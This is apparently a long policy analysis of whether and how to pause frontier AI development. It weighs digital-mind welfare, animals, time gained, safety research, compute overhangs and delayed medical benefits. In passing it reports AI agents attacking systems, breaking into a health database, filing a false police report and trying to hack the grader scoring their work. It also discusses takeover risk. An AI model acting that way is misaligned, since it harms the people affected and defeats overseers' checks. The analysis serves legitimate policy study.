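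The complaint cites real incidents, including the OpenAI agents' attack in July, agents gaining access to an Australian government health database, and agents submitting a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders at length. The quotations are good evidence that the leaders knew of a danger, but poor evidence of its size. Amodei's 25% estimate, for instance, covered more than extinction.

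Swenson reports that the plaintiffs say they were injured by having to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI, a far smaller harm than extinction. A court could accept that claim and still hesitate to halt an industry over harms that haven't happened. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 13 November.

States have brought related cases. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until they had further safeguards. Eight other states want a court order barring self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. These demands resemble a conditional moratorium more than a referendum, since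 a company could meet them through oversight or proof of safety without consulting the public.

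## How digital minds and animals change the case

The argument from consent is about people, but a launch could also greatly affect beings that nobody can consult. Some future AI systems may have feelings, and they could outnumber humans many times over, as the animals that people farm and fish already do. Advanced AI might end people's use of these animals, or expand it and make it harder to stop.

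### Why AI systems might have welfare

A being has welfare if its life can go well or badly for it. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin define a digital mind as a conscious individual whose mental states come from computer hardware instead of a brain. A being is conscious if it feels like something to be that being, as it does for someone with a sore foot but not for someone in dreamless sleep.

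Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so a computer that did the right processing would be conscious. Others think only living things can be conscious. Mogensen and colleagues consider the question too uncertain to rule out digital minds. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2023 suggested a 5 to 10% chance that then-current language models were conscious and at least a 25% chance that digital minds would exist within a decade.

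Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, thinks even this much openness is dangerous. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he states that AI systems do not feel or suffer, and criticises Anthropic for training Claude on a document that calls its moral status uncertain. He fears that nobody could control a powerful system that believed it had rights. That is a reason to be careful about what companies teach their models, but it is not evidence about whether the models feel anything. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) do address that question in *The Rights Monster*, arguing that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, though they don't rule out artificial consciousness.

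If digital minds are possible, there could soon be very many of them. Once a company has trained one, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Faster hardware might also let a single mind experience many lifetimes in a few hours. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects possibly hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts systems with outward signs of a mind, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. People might reasonably worry about these systems, but perhaps none of them would suffer.

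Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 specialists about digital minds, meaning systems that really are conscious. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that somebody would create one by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. If the first arrived by 2040, the median forecast was that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already took the subject seriously.

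### Metzinger's moratorium

Because of this uncertainty, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that evolution has already caused one explosion of suffering, because suffering drives animals to learn. Companies could cause a second if machines that suffered turned out to learn faster.

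He proposes four conditions that any being must meet in order to suffer:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a bad state as its own.
3. Some of its states feel bad, so that it wants them to end.
4. It cannot step back from those states, which seem to it simply real.

If engineers could reliably block any one of these conditions, the resulting system could not suffer. The moratorium is meant to give researchers time to find out whether this is possible, and Metzinger would lift it early or extend it depending on what they learned. He admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering may be what first produces it.

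*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, a 2024 reply, objects that the proposal makes a category error by ascribing to one kind of thing a property that only another kind can have.

Metzinger's argument needs only that nobody yet knows whether *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* is right about machines.

Unlike a frontier pause, his ban would stop a neuroscientist from trying to build a small conscious robot but would permit a much more capable AI if developers had good reason to think it felt nothing. The two policies would have nearly the same effect if advanced AI is conscious by default, as Barnett expects. He notes that developers train AI on human culture, and that sentience seems to have evolved separately in mammals and octopuses, which suggests that it is useful.

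### Feelings without a shared ancestry

Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to research wild animal welfare. In *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, Elmore (2024) argues that people can infer what a dog feels because its brain and ours descend from a common ancestor's. When a dog yelps and limps, we have good reason to think it is in pain.

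Language models don't share an evolutionary history with us, as animals do. They learned their words from us, but any feelings they have may not match those words. A model might enjoy giving a correct answer, or give it to escape something terrible. Its feelings might also be unrelated to its behaviour. Asking a chatbot whether it is happy therefore tells us very little.

This is a good argument against relying on what models report, but it gives no basis for choosing how long to wait. Elmore accepts that people may never learn what created minds experience. If they never do, a thirty-year pause would leave them as ignorant as a two-year one, so her argument would support permanent relinquishment. She would be less worried about an accurate emulation of a human brain, since it would share our structure.

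Many specialists share her caution. Caviola and Saad asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, setting aside enforcement, and only 8 of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad. Some also thought little would be lost by waiting, because people could still benefit from AI that isn't conscious. They would be wrong if Barnett is right that AI's benefits and consciousness come together.

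### Arriving later and more slowly

A "digital minds takeoff" is researchers' term for the change from a world without digital minds to one with a great many. Its speed matters because a thousand minds that doubled in number every month would exceed a billion in under two years, less time than many legislatures need to pass a law. A later takeoff would give scientists time to look for signs of suffering and governments time to decide what protections to offer.

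Delay also has drawbacks for digital minds. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents worried that computing power would build up during a moratorium, so that digital minds would arrive suddenly and in huge numbers when it ended. People will probably make mistakes with the first digital minds, and it would be better if those mistakes affected a thousand minds rather than a billion. The first developers after a long ban might also be less scrupulous than today's.

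Work on these scenarios tentatively favours slower and later takeoffs, but doesn't settle whether a takeoff should happen at all. A frontier pause would delay the takeoff but could make it faster. Pacing would slow it more, especially if the rules also limited how quickly companies could copy AI systems.

### When a pause multiplies weaker minds

A frontier pause stops developers from building stronger models, but people can still run any number of weaker ones. Suppose one strong model can do the work of ten weaker ones, and each weaker one suffers a fifth as much. A pause that led companies to use the ten weaker models instead would double the suffering.

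A reader who raised this problem with Elmore compared it to giving up beef for chicken, which may spare one cow but lead someone to eat more than a hundred chickens in its place. Elmore agrees that a pause could in principle have this effect, but thinks the extra time to learn is worth more. She adds that a simple demand is more persuasive, because people understand why someone is a vegetarian but not why someone would eat certain wild fish and refuse chicken. She may be right about campaigning, but that does not reduce the number of copies.

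The danger depends mostly on whether existing models feel anything. If they don't, running more of them harms nobody, and a pause may stop developers from building the first models that suffer. If they do, a pause protects few of them unless it also limits how people use them, and even the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would leave them running. Shiller expects consumer demand to limit the number of digital minds more than computing power does, and thinks the largest group will most likely be virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters. A government worried about their welfare could regulate those products directly.

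### Barnett's case against waiting

Barnett agrees that AI systems may deserve protection, but he wants laws against mistreating them instead of a moratorium. He argues against delaying fifty years to think about the problem. If society then passes laws it could have passed at the start, the delay achieved nothing. If AI lives would be bad even with those laws, the right policy is never to create such systems.

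This argument leaves out what people might learn during a moratorium. A law against hurting pigs works because vets know what hurts a pig, but nobody could yet write an equivalent law for language models. The chance to learn justifies a moratorium only while research is making progress, however.

He also thinks a long ban would change the culture of the society that imposed it. To keep the ban in force, governments, schools and the media would have to stress the dangers of creating new minds, and people could remain afraid after the ban ended. They might then reject other ways of spreading life, such as settling space. If those attitudes became permanent, an enormous number of happy lives would never exist.

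Fear of a technology can last, but restrictions don't always produce it. The United States in effect barred federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation from the mid-1970s until 1993, and the practice still became widely accepted, though this restriction was much milder than a global ban. Barnett also argues as if the ban would create hostility, when much of it already exists. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* cites a survey in which 69% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI. One commenter on that essay, who values happiness as much as the avoidance of suffering, would let a moratorium expire after 20 to 50 years so that it did not become a habit.

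### If AI lives count as much as human ones

Barnett's most radical objection is to the survival standard itself. The case for a long delay assumes that human extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett argues that extinction by asteroid would do this but extinction by AI might not, because the AI systems that replaced people could build their own civilisation. An impartial utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, has no reason to prefer happy humans to equally happy machines.

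A critic said this sounded like excusing genocide as long as the replacements were happier. Barnett replied that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy for the eight billion people who died, but not a loss on a cosmic scale.

The shared example can show how much depends on this. Let *q* be the value of a civilisation of AI systems that had killed everyone, as a share of the value of one in which people survived. The earlier rule for when to launch becomes

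*r* = *b* / ((*b* + *k*)(1 − *q*))

where *r* is the launch risk, *b* the background risk of 0.1% a year and *k* the 10% rate of safety progress. It assumes that a background catastrophe would leave neither people nor AI.

| Value of an AI civilisation compared with one that includes people | Launch when AI risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 30 years |
| Half | 2% | 23 years |
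| 90% | 10% | 7 years |
| 95% or more | 20% (today's level) | almost none |

Barnett's argument therefore removes the long-term case for waiting only if the two civilisations are almost equally valuable. If the AI systems had an even chance of feeling nothing but were otherwise as valuable as people, their expected value would be halved and the best wait would still be 23 years. Barnett could answer that AI might also create far more value than humanity would, but a conscious AI civilisation would have to be worth twice as much as ours to bring the average back to equality. Even if the two were equally valuable, the interests of people alive today could still justify a pause of up to about ten years on the shared numbers.

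Another reader suggested that someone who cares about AI lives should want a pause so that people can build better minds, for instance by learning to make them cooperative. Barnett doubted that people would use the time that way. They might instead spend it making AI more obedient and human control more permanent, which could be worse for the AI.

### Elmore's asymmetry

Elmore replies to Barnett that failing to create a happy being wrongs nobody, but creating one that suffers is wrong. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. If a company could create a hundred minds, 99 happy and one in agony, a classical utilitarian would probably approve, since the happiness could outweigh the agony. On a strict version of the asymmetry, the 99 happy lives give no reason to go ahead, and the one in agony gives a strong reason not to.

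Taken this strictly, the view would also imply that having children is wrong, because some of the people born each year will have terrible lives. Most people who find the asymmetry plausible would want to avoid that conclusion. They could say that parents usually have good reason to expect a decent life for their child and know how to comfort it, while the makers of a new kind of mind would not know what hurts it or how to help.

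Besides the asymmetry, Elmore makes two other arguments. She expects a mind picked at random from all possible minds to be more likely to suffer than to flourish, though she has not yet set out her reasons. She also thinks the danger of undetectable suffering should worry classical utilitarians. Caviola and Saad's respondents leaned slightly towards expecting digital minds to have positive welfare, with about 20% expecting it to be negative overall. The optimists argued that companies might design systems to enjoy their work. The pessimists argued that training might hurt and that users might treat conscious systems as tools.

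### How the verdict changes

The case for delay depends on whether the new lives would be good and whether waiting would improve how people treat them. Suppose digital minds exist from launch until a century from now, and that under today's treatment their lives have a combined value of either 10 or −10 points a year. Each year of delay raises that value by 0.2 points, leaves it unchanged or lowers it by 0.2. The example leaves out extinction and human interests, and assumes that today's systems feel nothing.

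| Lives under today's treatment | Effect of delay on treatment | No slowdown | Pacing (6 months) | Pause (2 years) | Moratorium (30 years) | Relinquishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | better | 1,000 | 1,005 | 1,019 | 1,120 | 0 |
| Good | none | 1,000 | 995 | 980 | 700 | 0 |
| Good | worse | 1,000 | 985 | 941 | 280 | 0 |
| Bad | better | −1,000 | −985 | −941 | −280 | 0 |
| Bad | none | −1,000 | −995 | −980 | −700 | 0 |
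| Bad | worse | −1,000 | −1,005 | −1,019 | −1,120 | 0 |

If AI lives are good, a moratorium is best when it improves treatment, and launching now is best otherwise. If they are bad, relinquishment beats the other four options in every case. But where delay helps, waiting 75 years would be even better, because treatment would have improved enough by then to make the lives worth living. The last row is the least intuitive, because it implies that someone who expects AI lives to be bad should oppose a temporary pause if it would make people crueller or let a larger population appear at once.

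Under Elmore's asymmetry, positive scores carry no weight, so relinquishment is never worse than launching. For a classical utilitarian, how well minds are treated matters more than lost time if the future is long. Over ten thousand years, a two-year pause would lose only 0.02% of total value, and a lasting improvement in treatment of about 0.02% would make up for it.

### Animals

Farmers and slaughterhouses kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Fishing fleets catch roughly one to two trillion wild fish, and fish farms kill on the order of a hundred billion more. Many of these animals live in severe confinement or die slowly. If their welfare counts even a small fraction as much as ours, AI's effect on farming and fishing could matter more than its effect on human jobs or incomes.

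Advanced AI could end most of this by making substitutes that are cheaper and taste better, including meat grown from animal cells. But it could also make farming more profitable, with machines that feed, monitor and slaughter animals with almost no workers. People tend to eat more meat as they get richer, so an AI boom might raise demand. Better technology may not be enough to end the practice, since Italy and several American states have banned the sale of cultivated meat.

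The next table compares two extreme cases, in which a launch immediately either ends the farming of land animals or doubles it. The number of animals farmed otherwise stays at 80 billion a year.

| Option | Land animals killed in the next 30 years if AI ends farming | If AI doubles farming |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 0 | 4.8 trillion |
| Pacing | 40 billion | 4.76 trillion |
| Pause | 160 billion | 4.64 trillion |
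| Conditional moratorium | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Permanent relinquishment | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion |

If the two cases are equally likely and delay doesn't change the odds, all five options have the same expected total. Anyone who thinks farming is more likely to end than to double has a reason, for the animals' sake, to launch early. This count leaves out human deaths, and by this measure alone human extinction would be a good outcome, because it would also end farming.

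A pause could also change the odds that animal farming ends rather than grows. Over a century, ending it instead of doubling it would spare 16 trillion animals. Raising the chance of ending it by one percentage point would therefore spare 160 billion on average, as many as farmers would kill during a two-year pause. If campaigners could use those two years to win lasting protections, the pause would probably be good for animals even if AI would eventually have helped them anyway.

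There is very little evidence about which outcome is more likely. One historical hint, which Mogensen and colleagues note, is that factory farming emerged even though people already saw animals as worthy of concern.

That slightly strengthens the worry that AI would entrench farming, because sympathy alone did not protect animals from earlier technology. But factory farming appealed to people partly because it made meat cheap, and if substitutes became even cheaper, the same motive would help animals. The 50% used above is a guess, and a modest change to it would reverse the conclusion about whether a pause is good for animals.

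## How much danger a pause would remove

The shared example assumes that each year of pause gives researchers a full extra year for safety work, and that each year of that work cuts the launch risk by a tenth. Both assumptions are guesses, and much of the disagreement about pausing is over whether they hold. A policy removes little danger if it gains little time or if researchers can't use the time well.

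### How fast AI is advancing

The time a policy gains depends on how fast AI would advance without it. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

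Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of AI capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says that growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check it.

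If METR is right, a month's delay now holds back about twice as much progress as it would have in 2024, and people have half as long to prepare for any given level of capability. But a pause would mainly protect people from models that don't exist yet. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe.

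### What a waiting period gains

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time Amodei's proposed waiting period would gain. Its model, which *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) explains, has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The model extrapolates the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, and adjusts for the growth of computing power and for AI's help with research.
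2. AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. This stage ends when AI can do all AI research without people.
3. AI improves itself. Progress speeds up if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise the acceleration may fizzle out until developers have more computing power.

Lifland used the model to test a wait of 60 to 90 days. This would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. Postponing the initial training of one AI model by six weeks, while other research continued, would cause a delay of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is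 slightly too low.

Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that research continues with the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest. For example, if the older model makes research 1.7 times as fast and the newest would make it 1.8 times as fast, the rule slows research by about 6%, so a year's work takes three weeks longer. The slowdown grows as AI does more of the research, because each delayed model also delays its successors.

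Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but on these figures the waiting period alone would not provide it. His capability thresholds could add much more time, but only if developers failed to meet them for a long time.

These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The model's creators say that data support only some of its settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland's results agree with those of Gould and Bostock, but both come from the same model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

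That model has also needed a large correction. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR's findings imply that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for fully automated coding was mid-2032. Eleven months later, he and his colleagues thought AI would probably become able to do all AI research, a harder task, in 2027.

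A rival model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) suggests this may be too fast. It separates two kinds of research taste. The first is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at full scale, which developers can check and train AI to do. The second is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at the second skill as quickly as at the first, AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything by June 2027 in the model. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month shift is several times as large as the one caused by the waiting period.

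### Gaining a year or more

To gain more time, governments would have to restrict something developers need, such as computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company starts at 64%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The company would log every job on its chips, and an independent auditor would check how it classified them.

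The company could still use the chips to serve customers and do safety research, so a cap would give up fewer of AI's present benefits than a halt that left the chips idle. Larsen and Dean still think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario recommended by their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

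Computing restrictions would work even better if AI could not accelerate its own development through software alone. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, so an ability that would have taken three years to arrive would take six. But the model assumes there is no runaway improvement in software, which is the scenario supporters of a pause fear most.

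Rivalry with China limits how long the United States can slow down alone. If American developers were six months ahead and stopped completely, China would catch up in six months. If the Americans continued at half of China's pace, China would need a year to catch up. If they matched China's pace, they would keep their six-month lead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down considerably without losing its lead. It is only a few months ahead of China in research but has about nine times as much computing power for AI. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. If so, a capability twelve months away at full speed would be about 23 months away at China's pace, and slowing to that pace would gain the United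 States nearly a year.

China's pace also depends partly on America's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that if America paused, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate or steal. If a foreign government stole the newest American model, most of the lead could disappear overnight, which could shorten the time available. Parrack would use part of the extra time to secure the laboratories against such theft.

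### What a year of safety work achieves

Amodei thinks researchers could have done little with extra time in 2023, but could now study failures like the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take control of computers across the whole internet, so he wants researchers to learn from these failures while the damage is still small.

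In November, Amodei added that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

Lifland doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI helps them. He expects the work to take many years, and he thinks the companies' plans for using AI to help with it are vague.

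Amodei's and Lifland's positions are closer than they sound. Suppose two years of work would halve a 20% risk, which would count as greatly reducing it. If the risk kept halving every two years, getting from 20% to 1% would take more than eight years. Amodei could be right about how much a short delay would achieve, and Lifland about how long it takes to become safe. They still disagree about whether anyone should launch after the first two years.

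The events of 2026 don't reveal the true rate. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, and that it cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns. Developers are evidently finding failures, and in this case they acted on one. But their methods had not prevented the failures, and finding more of them could mean that AI is behaving worse or that people are looking harder. METR could use test scores to estimate how fast capabilities were improving, but no similar score measures the chance that a future superintelligence will kill everyone.

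For this reason, experts who want a pause often want it to last until a condition is met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

The table combines estimates of the time gained with three rates of safety progress. It shows how many percentage points each policy removes from a 20% launch risk:

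| Policy | Time gained | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | under 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 15% cap on research computing | 1 year | 0.4 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Two-year pause | 2 years | 0.8 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Plan A | 10 years | 3.7 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| Thirty-year moratorium | 30 years | 9.1 | 19.2 | 20.0 |

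Continuing without a slowdown removes none of the danger, and permanent relinquishment removes all 20 points. If a pause removes danger at the slowest rate, even its first year removes less than the 0.75 points needed to break even for people alive today.

A pause's timing can matter as much as its length. Under Bostrom's assumption that safety work goes fastest just after developers have the system they mean to launch, a four-month pause at that point would remove about six points of risk, compared with 0.7 if risk fell at a steady 10% a year. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* likewise recommends moving slowly through the range of capabilities where work reduces risk most. A waiting period spreads the delay over every new model, so it can't save all of it for that stage.

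It does, however, give researchers time to test each new model before anyone deploys it. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor and then test that exact version. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some dangers, such as the behaviour of large swarms, take longer to appear.

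### Would research stall?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would make alignment research worse. Researchers improve a system by watching it fail, correcting it and trying again, and a pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, and Belrose thought the theories they produced had done little good and some harm. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions.

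No pause followed, and researchers did learn from stronger models, as she had predicted. Her optimism about alignment has held up less well. She thought the field was making great progress and found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, but three years later AI agents were breaking into other organisations' computers.

Belrose was optimistic partly because developers can inspect and alter every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the system's score. She argued that a secret plan to kill people would not help the score, so training would tend to remove it. This is reassuring only if good behaviour is the easiest way to score well. When agents can raise their score by hacking the grader, training can teach them to do that.

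Her argument about feedback is also weaker against a pause today, because researchers could keep experimenting on models far more capable than GPT-4. If they ran out of useful work, governments could allow a slightly stronger model and then pause again. That would require a way to lift the pause in small steps, which a simple ban lacks.

Larsen and Dean's cap covers any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. If alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, as Belrose claims, a strict cap could still hold back some of the research that a pause is supposed to allow. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%, which would make up for some of the loss.

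### Bostrom's list of failures

Bostrom lists fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The table gives most of them with a possible reply:

| What could go wrong | Reply |
|---|---|
| A pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people refuse a later one. | This was a serious worry in 2023, but there is much more to study now. |
| Nobody heeds the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave them lose credibility. | Laboratories ignored the 2023 letter, yet support for slowing down has grown. |
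| Regulation produces paperwork instead of safety. | Paperwork alone can't satisfy an audited limit on computing power. |
| Campaigning draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies the race. | The largest powers are already competing over AI. |
| Campaigners become extreme, opinion polarises, or the industry closes ranks. | Heads of leading AI companies have themselves called for slower progress. |
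| A recession makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources. | Businesses could keep adopting existing AI. |
| People remain exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce. | Better AI could also add dangers, and governments can restrict existing systems. |
| Countries cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. | Inspectors can monitor large data centres, and an unrestricted race could also cause conflict. |
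| Enforcement pushes the world towards totalitarianism. | Governments control nuclear material without a world tyranny, though controls on cheap chips would be more intrusive. |

Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. But he accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do some good, such as by increasing funding for safety research.

Many of these cases describe a failed pause and, as one critic pointed out in dismissing them, don't show that a successful one would be bad. But governments can choose only whether to attempt a pause, so they have to consider both outcomes. In the shared example, a successful two-year pause removes 3.8 points of risk. An attempt with an even chance of success is worthwhile on survival grounds if failure would add less than 3.8 points. If the chance of success is one in four, failure must add less than about 1.3 points.

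### Work that moves elsewhere

Belrose expected that during a national pause, some developers would work illegally and rent computers abroad, while the least cautious researchers would move to countries without a pause. Other governments would then invest more in AI to overtake the country that had paused. Research would probably continue in the places where people cared least about safety.

Researchers can move much more easily than data centres. If the United States has nine times China's computing power, a company that left would struggle to find enough chips to work at the same pace. A national pause would therefore still slow frontier AI development for a time. The slowdown would be smaller if the government let foreign developers rent American chips, or if companies built new data centres abroad.

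An exemption for the military could be worse, since a military programme could use the chips already in the country. Bostrom warns that moving AI work from companies to the armed forces could bring more destructive uses, less democratic oversight and less competent alignment work. The move could also make it easier for a small group to seize power. A pause could reduce these risks by applying the same limits to military laboratories and giving inspectors the necessary security clearance. If a government refused, its frontier programme would continue and fewer outsiders would be able to see what it was building.

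### Stockpiled computing power

Barnett fears that chips would pile up during a pause, creating a stockpile called an overhang. If they did, capabilities might jump so far when the pause ended that people would have little chance to notice and correct failures along the way.

Belrose pointed out that the computing power a given sum can buy had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow about 1.7-fold during a two-year pause and 16-fold over ten years. After thirty years, about $120 would buy as much computing power as the $500,000 worth of chips that Scher and colleagues' treaty would monitor. Bostrom considers a similar case, in which anyone could eventually run a dangerous model on a home computer. A long moratorium would therefore have to restrict progress in chips as well as training.

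Even a short pause could leave a large stockpile of computing power if companies kept building data centres. ronbodkin's model assumes computing power grows by 180% a year, which would multiply it nearly eightfold in two years. Companies would probably build less if they couldn't train new models, but they might keep building to be ready for the restart. In the shared example, a jump that made a launch a quarter more dangerous would cancel the whole benefit of a two-year pause.

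Research advances can also accumulate during a pause. In *Cruxes for overhang*, one participant worries that limits on computing power would push researchers to look for fundamentally more efficient methods, which might work even better at large scale. Another replies that companies already have strong reasons to look for them. A ban on such research would reduce this danger but would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large data centres.

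Belrose once thought a pause would replace gradual AI progress with a sudden takeoff. She expected gradual progress by default and cited Christiano's case for it. Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, even without a pause. An overhang from pausing could still make things worse, but progress without a pause no longer looks safely gradual.

Waiting periods largely avoid building up a stockpile of algorithms and chips that could speed up AI development once a pause ends. annawang's version restricts how developers use a new model but lets them keep training it, because stopping the training would let better algorithms accumulate. Larsen and Dean's cap leaves more of a stockpile, since a company could quickly move chips from serving customers back to research.

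After a full pause, governments could raise the limit on training gradually. If computing power kept growing at 180% a year and the limit rose by 360% a year, developers would need about four years to start using all the computing power stockpiled during a two-year pause. If the limit rose no faster than computing power normally does, companies that obeyed it would make no jump. But the unused chips would still exist, so a developer that broke the rules could make the eightfold jump at once.

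## What benefits a pause would postpone

The calculations for people alive today assumed that a successful launch would help everyone at once. How much people would actually lose from a year's delay depends on what stronger AI would achieve and how quickly its discoveries would reach patients.

In September 2026 Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Those 5 to 10 years would begin only once powerful AI existed. Lockwood, in notes on the essay, quotes him as "very skeptical" that a century's progress could fit into one year. Bostrom hopes for still more from superintelligence, including cures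 for every disease and therapies that would make old people young again.

### From a discovery to a treatment

A new drug usually begins with a target, such as a protein that helps cause a disease, and a molecule that acts on it. Companies then test the drug on people in three phases before a regulator decides whether to approve it. The table gives average times for trials and review from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Its figure for the time before trials is the median for nine American start-ups, from *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*.

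| Step | Typical time | What more capable AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a drug | 5 years | most of it |
| Phase I: is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | planning and recruitment |
| Phase II: does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | planning and recruitment |
| Phase III: does it work better than the alternative? | 3.3 years | recruitment and data analysis, but not the time patients take to respond |
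| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | preparing and checking the application |
| Manufacture and delivery | months to many years | planning, but not a shortage of money or clinics |

A drug therefore takes about 15 years to reach its first patients outside trials. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. If that increase lasts, it will delay each new drug by about as much as a one-year pause would.

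Amodei suggested in an interview that clinical trials could take about a year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI doubled that rate, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, but each drug would still take as long to test.

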